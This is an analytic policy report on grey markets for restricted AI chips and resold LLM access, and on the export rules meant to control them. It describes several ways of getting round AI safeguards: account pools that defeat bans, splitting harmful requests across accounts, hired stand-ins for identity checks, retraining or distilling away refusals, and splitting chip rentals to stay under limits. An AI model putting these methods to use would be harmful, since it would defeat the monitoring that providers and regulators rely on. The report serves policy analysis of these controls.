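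Prepayment protects the seller and leaves the buyer exposed. Suppose a broker makes a profit of π on each honest sale, and after each sale there is a probability δ that there will be another. If he stays honest, he can expect to make π/(1 − δ) in total. If he takes a prepayment of P and disappears, he makes P. Honesty pays only if

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\delta}\geq P$$

If the buyer prepays $3 million and the broker makes a profit of $200,000 per sale, the broker must expect at least 15 sales, including this one. If the buyer instead pays a 20% deposit and the rest after an inspection, three sales are enough.

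A shrinking market is dangerous for buyers because a broker who expects to be out of business soon has little reason to protect his reputation, unless his profit per sale has risen enough to compensate. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports one trader's prediction in November 2026 that supplies could run out within two or three months. According to the same article, many of the people advertising servers online could be middlemen or scammers.

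Escrow is one solution. A third party holds the money until the buyer has checked the goods, so the buyer does not have to trust the seller. But both have to trust the escrow agent, who could also become a witness against them.

Personal ties can also discourage cheating. In a classic 1989 study, the economist Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, shared news about dishonest agents and collectively refused to hire them, so an agent who cheated one merchant lost business with all of them. Others, including Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, have replied that the merchants also used courts. An introduction to a seller in Huaqiangbei could work in a similar way if the person making it would lose business when the seller cheats.

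Token customers need much less trust, because someone who prepays 50 yuan has only 50 yuan to lose. Qian reports that public lists rank the best-known transfer stations by current price and uptime. A station that keeps going offline will drop down the list, but one that swaps models or copies conversations may not, because its customers can't easily tell.

Informal buyers can also find substitutes for after-sales service. GamersNexus found that independent workshops in China salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. This helps when one chip fails, but it is a poor replacement for a manufacturer's warranty on a $3 million server.

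### Why informal chains split into specialised links

Specialisation arises partly because the tasks require different skills. Getting past a model provider's detection system takes a programmer, while passing its identity checks may take someone who can recruit people with real documents. Qian describes reverse engineers who study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse, and agents who travel to lower-income countries to find people willing to complete verification in person. Few resellers could do both well, and a specialist can sell to many of them.

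Splitting the work also limits what each participant knows. If investigators question Wu, he can identify his supplier in Hong Kong but not the company that first bought the server. His ignorance makes the rest of the chain harder to trace, though it may not be a legal defence, particularly if he avoided asking.

The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid putting NVIDIA hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. This creates business for intermediaries willing to own the servers and rent them out.

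The disadvantage is that every intermediary adds a mark-up and another chance of fraud. If five each add 10%, the final price is 61% higher. Each can also blame the previous one when a server arrives broken.

### Why do restricted chips cost more?

The price of an eight-chip B300 server in China rose from 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million by April 2026 and 22 million in December. In April, Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* attributed the increase up to that point to a crackdown on smuggling and a rush to secure chips.

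The premium depends on which foreign price one uses. The table draws on TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* for June, Downing for early November, Tom's Hardware for late November, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) for December. Freedom Bunker cites the South China Morning Post.

| 2026 | Price in China | Price abroad | Ratio |
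|---|---|---|---|
| June | $1.1m | $400,000 | 2.8 |
| Early November | $2.8m | $600,000 | 4.7 |
| Late November | $3m to $3.4m | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5.0 to 6.8 |
| December | $3m | $770,000 to $1.2m | 2.5 to 3.9 |

The ratio fell in December because the US price estimate was higher, not because servers in China were cheaper. Most of the Chinese figures are sellers' quotes, and buyers may have negotiated lower prices.

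Even so, the gap is too large for transport and lost shipments to explain. A smuggler who buys servers for $600,000 each and sells them for $3 million could lose four out of every five and still cover the purchase cost. If he paid a US price of $1.2 million, he could lose three out of five. The rest of the premium must either cover middlemen, other costs and the risk of prison, or be profit from scarcity.

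The US rule of November 2026 on remote access pushed rental prices down in the US and up in China. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s, some of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. The US rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, while one reseller said that rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since the middle of November. At the US rate, $3 million would rent eight chips for about six years, so buying an eight-chip server for that sum makes sense only for someone who can't rent at that rate or has a strong reason to own the server.

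A ban doesn't always produce a premium. During the Biden administration, Chinese data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Enough chips were probably getting through that their owners had to compete for customers. In early 2025, Blackwell servers in China cost only tens of thousands of dollars more than normal. Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden* reports that by mid-2026, renting AI computing power in China often cost as much as in the United States or more. Enforcement had tightened by then, but Chinese demand had also grown, so the price alone doesn't show how much of the rise was due to enforcement.

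### Why are resold tokens cheaper?

A token reseller does not have to move scarce goods across a border. Splitting up a subscription resembles parallel importing, except that the price gap is between two of the provider's plans instead of two countries. If providers charged subscribers by the token, this source of cheap access would disappear, and resellers would depend more on free credits, discounts and theft.

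The lack of recourse lowers the reseller's price further. Customers who might get the wrong model, or lose their prepaid balance when the reseller vanishes, will not pay as much as they would pay Anthropic if they had the choice. Smuggled servers also come without support, but in China the shortage outweighs the effect on price.

The token discount could also become a premium if providers closed resellers' accounts faster than the resellers could replace them. Access would then become scarce, and customers with no official alternative might pay more than the official price. The audit by Zhang and colleagues showed that some customers already do.

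## How do intermediaries affect control of dual-use capability?

Intermediaries make AI capability harder to control when they hide users from the companies that run the models, and easier to control when they check their customers and turn some away. The best-documented harm is distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models, partly through networks of resold accounts, but no independent party has published logs confirming this. There is much less evidence that attackers buy access from resellers. If someone could use an open-weight model instead, losing an intermediary probably delays their access to a capability by a few months at most.

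### What a proxy hides

When a request passes through a proxy, the provider can still read the text, and its filters can block requests for malware regardless of who sends them, but it can no longer link the request to a person. If the request reaches Claude, for example, Anthropic's safeguards still apply. Qian argues that the proxy's operator, rather than the provider, controls how the model runs for Chinese users, but this is true only if the operator has swapped in a different model.

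Linking a request to a person matters because a question about a flaw in hospital software could come from the hospital's security team or from an extortionist. The provider can consider a direct customer's name, employer and earlier requests, but when a request comes through a transfer station, it sees an account that somebody bought in bulk, whose history mixes many people's work.

Account bans are also much less effective when an intermediary routes requests through a pool of accounts. Suppose a user asks five times for help breaking into a water company's control system, and the provider closes the account that carried the requests. The user has no account with the provider, so the intermediary sends the sixth request through another account in the pool. The provider cannot tell that all six requests came from the same person, and other customers who shared the closed account may have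 done nothing wrong.

### Spreading requests across accounts and providers

Providers also look for patterns across accounts. Qian gives the example of Clio, an Anthropic system that found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write search-engine spam. She points out that a careful attacker could split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and send each from a different account. This would be much harder to detect than spam, which is repetitive. The danger is plausible, but she cites no case of it.

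Spreading traffic across many accounts can disguise its volume. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A programmer whose coding assistant sends 200 requests a day would pass that number in four days. A cap on each account low enough to stop the distillation campaigns would therefore have stopped ordinary customers too. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

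Traffic can also move between companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies send requests through direct APIs, cloud firms and aggregators, and switch automatically when a provider blocks one route. Each provider then sees only part of the traffic.

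Providers could share what they observe, and Anthropic says industry partners who had seen the same behaviour confirmed some of its findings. But providers are competitors, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what they share.

Bulk use leaves other traces. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies tell providers to look for accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These signs help to find distillers, who need a great many answers, but are of little use against someone who needs ten answers and asks for them over a week.

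### The evidence of distillation through proxies

Distillation is a standard technique. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) noted that Google distils larger models to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about large-scale copying that breaks the provider's terms and uses accounts that hide the copier's identity.

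In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so that its scores could guide another model's training. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, and matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

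The White House made a similar accusation in a memo of 23 April 2026, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the memo, as quoted by Lawfare, entities based mainly in China use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". The administration promised to share intelligence with US developers and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, but the memo imposed no penalties.

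Anthropic's later figures are much larger. The totals below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), and the daily averages are those totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
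| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On an average day in that July fortnight, DeepSeek had nearly six times as many exchanges as in the whole campaign that Anthropic reported in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

All of these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses. Anthropic also supports strict chip controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". But other companies have reported such activity too. Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI has reported several campaigns.

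It is less clear how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models. The US agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. But in the spring, even Just Security's article arguing for sanctions on the laboratories acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any of them. In October, after the agencies' advisory, EconoTimes still found no measure of distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

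### Laboratories or a consumer market?

Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the proxies as something a few laboratories designed to extract American models. She says most of the customers are ordinary people who just want to use Claude.

Her criticism applies more to the memo than to Anthropic. The passage Lawfare quotes mentions proxy accounts only as a tool of the campaigns. But Anthropic wrote that the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers, and that one of these networks also had unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say whether that network supplied most of the 24,000 accounts. If it did, many of the accounts also carried ordinary people's work, and the number of accounts is a poor measure of the laboratories' operations.

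The metadata led to DeepSeek's researchers, which a broad consumer market does not explain. But where they work does not establish what they were using Claude for, because programmers at an AI laboratory may, like anyone else, use it to write code. The US agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would suit everyday programming as well as distillation.

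At 200 requests per programmer per day, Alibaba's 1.6 million exchanges would take about 8,200 programmers, which is possible in a company of its size. DeepSeek's 860,000 would take about 4,300, but DeepSeek is a far smaller company, so ordinary programming is a much less convincing explanation for its traffic.

Anthropic also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is weak evidence of distillation, since programmers also often switch to a new model on the first day. It is harder to explain as ordinary work when a user requests the reasoning behind an answer they already have. The text of the prompts is therefore the best evidence of purpose, but Anthropic's February account includes only one approximate example.

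International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that on 30 September, OpenAI announced it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users but attributed only a core cluster to people linked to Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation. Some of the other users may have been a reseller's ordinary customers.

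Distillation in China also extends well beyond the accused laboratories. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for an article NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Collecting 5,000 answers does not require thousands of accounts. The review supports Qian's point that many different people want this data, but it does not establish how many of them use proxies to get it.

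Qian's account also has weaknesses. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that it relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. But she and Anthropic can both be right, because a laboratory can be a very large customer in a market that mostly serves other people. If so, punishing a few laboratories might reduce distillation while leaving the resellers in business. Closing the resellers would cut off many people who have never trained a model.

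### Safeguards that change with the host

When somebody downloads an open-weight model, only some of its safeguards come with it. Developers train many models to refuse certain requests, and the parameters retain the effects of this training. Filters that check questions and answers are separate programs, which each host can install, adjust or leave out. A host can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Two customers of one aggregator could therefore request the same model and get different answers to the same dangerous question, depending on which host the aggregator's software chose.

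There is little good data on how large these differences are. The audit by Zhang and colleagues included DeepSeek-Chat, whose parameters are public. With one kind of disguised request, reseller H's version gave more harmful answers than the official API, but it had the fingerprint of Google's Gemma 2 9B, so H may have been supplying a different model. Reseller E's model, which did match DeepSeek-Chat, was about as harmful as the official version with two of the disguises and less harmful with another. A better test would be to send the same requests to several authorised hosts of one open-weight model.

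Distillation may also remove safeguards. Anthropic says that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. In the White House memo, Kratsios wrote that distillation lets copiers deliberately strip out security protocols, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. A loss of safeguards is plausible even without deliberate removal, because someone who collects millions of programming answers gathers few refusals for the new model to learn from. The new model's limits then depend mostly on its developer, who may choose different ones. For example, Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic's February account includes no test of how a distilled model responds to dangerous requests.

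### More chips, more copies

Many open-weight models fit on one server with eight chips. Renting such a server with B300 chips would cost about $41,000 a month at US prices in late November 2026. An organised criminal group could probably afford this, and the November rule on large-scale rental would not apply to so few chips. Running thousands of copies at once to search for flaws in every company in a country would take far more servers, which the user would have to get from a cloud firm or a smuggler with a large stock.

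The computing power needed for training varies just as much. Training an existing Qwen model on 10,750 examples, as the Shanghai researchers did, probably takes a few servers, while training on tens of millions of exchanges takes much more computing power. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore urges the US government to address distillation and access to advanced chips together.

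Computing power and model access can partly replace each other. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Stricter chip controls may therefore make copied answers more valuable and increase the demand for proxies.

### Attacks through other people's accounts

Most known attacks that use someone else's AI access involve theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal group, which Anthropic suspects has links to the extortion gang ShinyHunters, stole AI API keys from software vendors that served one of its targets. The group used one key for about three weeks, during which it broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation.

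No reseller sold the criminals this access, but any company that stores its customers' keys can become an unwilling supplier, and requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a genuine customer. International Business Times UK reports that Anthropic often bans accounts within two hours of a distillation campaign starting. The difference between two hours and three weeks suggests that quiet use of a real account is much harder to detect than bulk use of fake ones, though a single theft cannot establish an average.

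The clearest allegation of misuse through a reseller is still in Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure keys, which concerned sexual images of celebrities rather than cyberattacks or weapons.

Qian also argues that a terrorist could get help with a biological weapon without leaving a trace by using the same methods as a programmer in Shenzhen. A transfer station would probably accept such a customer's money, but the provider's filters would still check the requests. Qian presents this scenario as a plausible risk rather than something that has happened. The possible harm is large enough to justify precautions without a known case, but the scenario should not count as evidence of how people use resellers today.

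### Intermediaries as checkpoints

An intermediary that can hide thousands of users can also check them. It can ask who owns a corporate customer, compare the name on a contract with the name on a payment, and refuse further orders. Even a transfer station may know more about its customers than Anthropic does, because those customers pay through WeChat or Alipay, which verify their users' identities. Chinese authorities could demand those records, but US investigators would struggle to get them.

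A few intermediaries are publicly known to have acted against misuse. One is the server seller that turned down the $170 million order supposedly for a Thai company. Another is Microsoft, which filed its lawsuit as the intermediary between OpenAI and the Azure customers whose keys were stolen. Refusals seldom become public unless they lead to a court case, so there may be many more.

Microsoft and the server seller both had a legitimate business to protect. An unauthorised reseller, by contrast, has an incentive to keep serving a laboratory that sends hundreds of thousands of requests a day. The laboratory brings in a lot of revenue, and Anthropic would ban the reseller's accounts even if it turned the laboratory away. An authorised aggregator has more reason to act, because the provider could cut off its supply.

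Checks also work better where customers have few alternatives. If a large cloud firm rejects a customer who wants 5,000 chips, that customer may have to look hard for another supplier, whereas a transfer station's customer can find one the same day.

### How long does a block delay a capability?

Anthropic's own defences seem to have had a large effect. In October 2026, the company said that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. It estimated that its classifiers could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. But the demand may have moved elsewhere. International Business Times UK cites anonymous sources saying that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. Nobody has published technical evidence for this claim.

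For an individual user, the main alternative to a closed model is an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute put two open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay, *D*:

$$D=\min(r,\;L-a+s)$$

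*r* is the time it takes to find another route to the closed model, *L* is the open-weight lag, *a* is how long the closed model has been out, and *s* is the time needed to get the open-weight model running. The formula applies while *a* is no greater than *L*.

For a programmer who can switch to another transfer station, *r* is a few hours, so the delay is too. Someone who has no other route to a closed model released a month ago, and who needs two weeks to set up a replacement, faces a delay of three and a half months if the lag is four months, or six and a half if it is seven. If the model has already been out for the whole lag, the delay is only the two weeks of setup.

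A delay of a few months can still be useful. If a new model is much better at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to find and fix some of them before attackers have anything equivalent. How much they gain depends on how quickly they install the fixes.

The estimate also assumes that blocking access does not change the lag. But several of the accused laboratories publish open-weight models, so if they rely heavily on distillation, closing the proxies would delay those models and lengthen the lag for everyone. Other Chinese laboratories reportedly borrow from these releases, so their models could be delayed too. A longer lag after the October safeguards would be some evidence of this, although tighter chip controls could have the same result.

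**Restricted models.** The lag figures are a poor guide to abilities that a developer offers only to vetted customers, such as a version of a model with fewer limits on cyber or biology work. A reseller cannot supply this version from a pool of ordinary accounts, and distillers have fewer chances to copy it. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra protections against cyber misuse. Keeping resellers away from restricted versions could therefore delay the spread of a capability by much more than four months, but a single stolen login could end that delay. The AI Security Institute measured only cyber tasks, on two models, so its results give no estimate for biology.

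An open-weight model may be able to do a task but need more attempts, and therefore more computing power, than a closed one. If it succeeds once in ten runs where the closed model succeeds every time, an attacker needs about ten times as many runs for the same result. Even after the model is released, an attacker without the chips for those runs can't use the capability, and cloud firms and chip sellers can still refuse to supply the attacker.

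**Uses that need scale.** Blocking resellers does little to stop someone who needs only a few answers, but it can make distillation or a large fraud operation much more expensive. Suppose a $200 subscription provides $5,000 worth of usage a month. If a reseller uses it evenly and loses the account after two hours, it gets only about $14 worth. Buying subscriptions would then cost far more than paying the official price for the same usage. A distiller facing such quick bans would need free or stolen accounts, or a provider that reacts more slowly. Anthropic's two hours run from the start of the campaign, however, so an account may be older than that when it is banned.

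## What duties can be placed on intermediaries, and do they work?

Governments and suppliers can require intermediaries to find out who their customers are, turn some of them away and report what they sell. These duties seem to work best on companies that have a legitimate business to protect and would be hard to replace. They do little against a trading company whose owners can quickly start again under another name. The most ambitious duty, a US rule of November 2026, requires sellers of AI chips to find out who will rent those chips. It took effect too recently for anyone to know how much computing power it has kept from Chinese companies.

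### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later when the Federal Register published it. Because it is an "interim final" rule, the Commerce Department could skip most of the usual rulemaking process, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies can comment until 18 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

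Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to chips with a combined TPP ("aggregate TPP") of more than 12 million. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

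Sellers need this licence only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that this includes awareness that such use is highly probable. Sellers must also obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, which must cover who owns or controls each one. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

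A seller therefore gains nothing by not asking. The presumption is much less useful against lies, because a front company in Bangkok can answer with a convincing list of Thai customers, and the seller still has to notice that the list is false.

The rule also covers access through an intermediary, such as a Singapore company that rents 2,000 H100 chips in Malaysia and trains a model to order for a Chinese client. Supplying the data centre with chips for this work requires a licence, even if the company provides the client only with models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the information they need about their customers' customers.

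These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later rents enough of its chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Anyone who supplies the chips without a licence has to warn the recipient of this in writing. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) had already warned operators who only house other companies' servers that US controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity".

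Data centres that already serve restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS was more lenient in June. Its guidance that month on Chinese-owned companies let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026).

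### Five countries and two exemptions

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal and can add other countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms' summaries do not list.

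Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, and the product, quantity and destination. WilmerHale notes that the exemption does not extend to the data-centre provision. An American cloud firm can therefore ship chips to its own Malaysian data centre without a licence, but it needs one before it rents 758 H100s there to Alibaba.

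The other exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users. It would suit ByteDance and Alibaba, but the same chips could train a language model when they aren't ranking videos, so someone has to check that the tenant uses them only for recommendations. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also found a contradiction between the rule, which exempts these systems, and its preamble, which says that operators serving them need a licence after 90 days.

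### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The same calculation for other hardware appears in the National Law Review.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
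| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low compared with earlier policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without an individual licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

The limit of 757 H100s is also low compared with the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that Lennart Heim thinks the most advanced models need. But a laboratory held to that limit could still train a model of the same class as DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, only more slowly. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same speed, 757 chips would take about five months. This estimate leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and V3 is now an old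 model.

Renting just under the limit is also affordable. At the US price of $7.19 per chip per hour in late November, 222 B300s would cost about $1.15 million a month.

### Could a tenant split its demand across several sites?

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres. The definition, as quoted by The Legal 500, covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A cloud firm therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two linked data centres.

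A Chinese company that wanted 5,000 H100s could rent about 715 at each of seven unrelated, unlinked data centres without any of them exceeding the limit. Under BIS's reading of its 2023 rule, the company could use no more than half of each site's total computing power, so each site would need at least 1,430 chips. Finding seven such sites would be inconvenient but possible.

How useful the 5,000 chips would be depends on the work. Chips training one large model must constantly exchange results, which is difficult between distant sites, and connecting the sites for this purpose might make them "linked". Answering users' requests and running many small experiments are much easier to split up, because each request or experiment can run independently. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more than everyday use, and Chinese companies mainly wanted these chips for training.

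According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule is also unclear about whether chips used by separate restricted companies count together. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has access to 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. If the chips count together, the second firm's lease could make the first firm's lease a problem.

When the definition misses a case, BIS can still inform a company in writing that it needs a licence to supply particular items to a particular customer or destination. But BIS first has to find out about the arrangement, and seven landlords who don't know about each other are unlikely to report it.

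### Other ways to control intermediaries

The November rule adds to several existing and proposed controls. Each acts on a different link in the chain, so each has a different weakness.

| Control | Link it acts on | What someone has to know | Common way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Data centre and tenant | Who owns the tenant, who benefits, how many chips it uses | Unlinked sites or hidden ownership |
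| Entity List | Any supplier and a named company | The company's name | A new company |
| Supplier's own checks | Seller and buyer | The real end user | False documents or a less careful seller |
| Location checks | Chip and place | Where the chip is | Renting instead of smuggling |
| KYC by compute providers | Cloud firm and customer | The customer's identity and owners | Front companies, or clouds outside the scheme |
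| Model providers' access rules | Provider and account holder | Who really uses the account | Resellers, hired identities or another provider |

### The Entity List and its subsidiaries problem

A listing is powerful against a company that needs new hardware and can't easily change its name. Until September 2025, it applied only to the company BIS had named, not to legally separate subsidiaries, as Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains. BIS then extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties owned 50% or more of, directly or indirectly. Their stakes were added together, so a distributor owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was covered. Sellers who could not determine a company's ownership had to apply for a licence.

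The extension to subsidiaries lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to Federal Register (2025). BIS later prolonged the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). BIS therefore has to name subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Megaspeed's. A subsidiary that BIS has overlooked, or one created after the listing, can keep buying unless another rule applies.

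### Checks by sellers

Sellers' own checks stopped the $170 million order for a supposed Thai buyer, but allegedly failed to detect the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. The difference seems to be whether anyone independently tests the buyer's answers. A buyer can falsify a form much more easily than it can prepare for an unannounced visit by someone outside the sales team.

A refusal also protects only the seller who makes it, because the buyer can try another seller. Katten advises data centres to forbid resale in their contracts and to reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. An honest company can use these clauses once it discovers a problem, but it still has to discover the problem itself.

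### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would test one of the buyer's answers without a visit. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored in its hardware, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds comes from a distance *d* of at most

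$$d\leq\frac{200\,t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

If the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. It could be in southern Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. He could also disconnect the chip, but the missing reply would be a reason to investigate.

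As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a location-verification mechanism in advanced chips before export. Sellers would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that verifies chips' location. An optional check does little to stop smuggling, because a buyer who plans to send the chips to China won't install it.

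Compulsory location checks could have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme, because dummy servers can't respond to them. They would not help with rental, where the chip is where the owner said it would be. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organisation RAND, described a data centre near Singapore with a large NVIDIA cluster. Its developer was also working with the Chinese company GDS on the site next door. A location check could not establish whose engineers were logging in to the cluster.

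### Customer checks by cloud firms

Proposals to make cloud firms identify their customers predate the concern about AI chips. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud services, mainly because hackers were renting servers under false names. The department published a draft rule in January 2024. It covered both cloud firms and foreign resellers of American cloud services, and would have required reports when foreign customers trained large AI models. The rule was still a draft a year later, when *Managing the Risks of China’s Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) counted it among Washington's growing set of technology restrictions on China.

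Such a scheme would fill a gap in the November rule, which does not apply to data centres inside the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company that loses its lease in Malaysia could look for one in Virginia. Chinese companies have rented from American cloud providers before. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said on the same podcast that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other clouds.

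With KYC checks, the US government would at least know who these customers were. Because the draft never took effect, there are no results to judge it by. Megaspeed's contract approvals did not identify the end users, which shows that checking only the name on the contract can miss them.

### Model providers' own rules

In April 2026, Anthropic began checking the identity of some users, in addition to its September 2025 ban on Chinese-owned companies. The ownership rule works best against companies that answer honestly. A Singapore subsidiary loses its account if it admits to having a Chinese parent, but a programmer who buys from a transfer station is never asked about ownership.

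Resellers hire stand-ins to pass identity checks. A month after Anthropic introduced new checks, Qian still found Claude tokens selling for about a seventh of the official price. If the checks had made accounts scarce, the resale price should have risen. But a month may have been too short for that, and resellers could have been using up old accounts.

If Anthropic's figures for its later safeguards are right, monitoring account behavior seems to have worked better against distillation than checking identities, because it is harder to hide millions of unusual requests than to pass an identity check.

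### Why closing a shell company achieves so little

The effect of removing an intermediary depends on how long it worked before anyone noticed and how long its replacement takes. If each one works for *w* months and takes *r* months to replace, the share of time for which supply stops is

$$B=\frac{r}{r+w}$$

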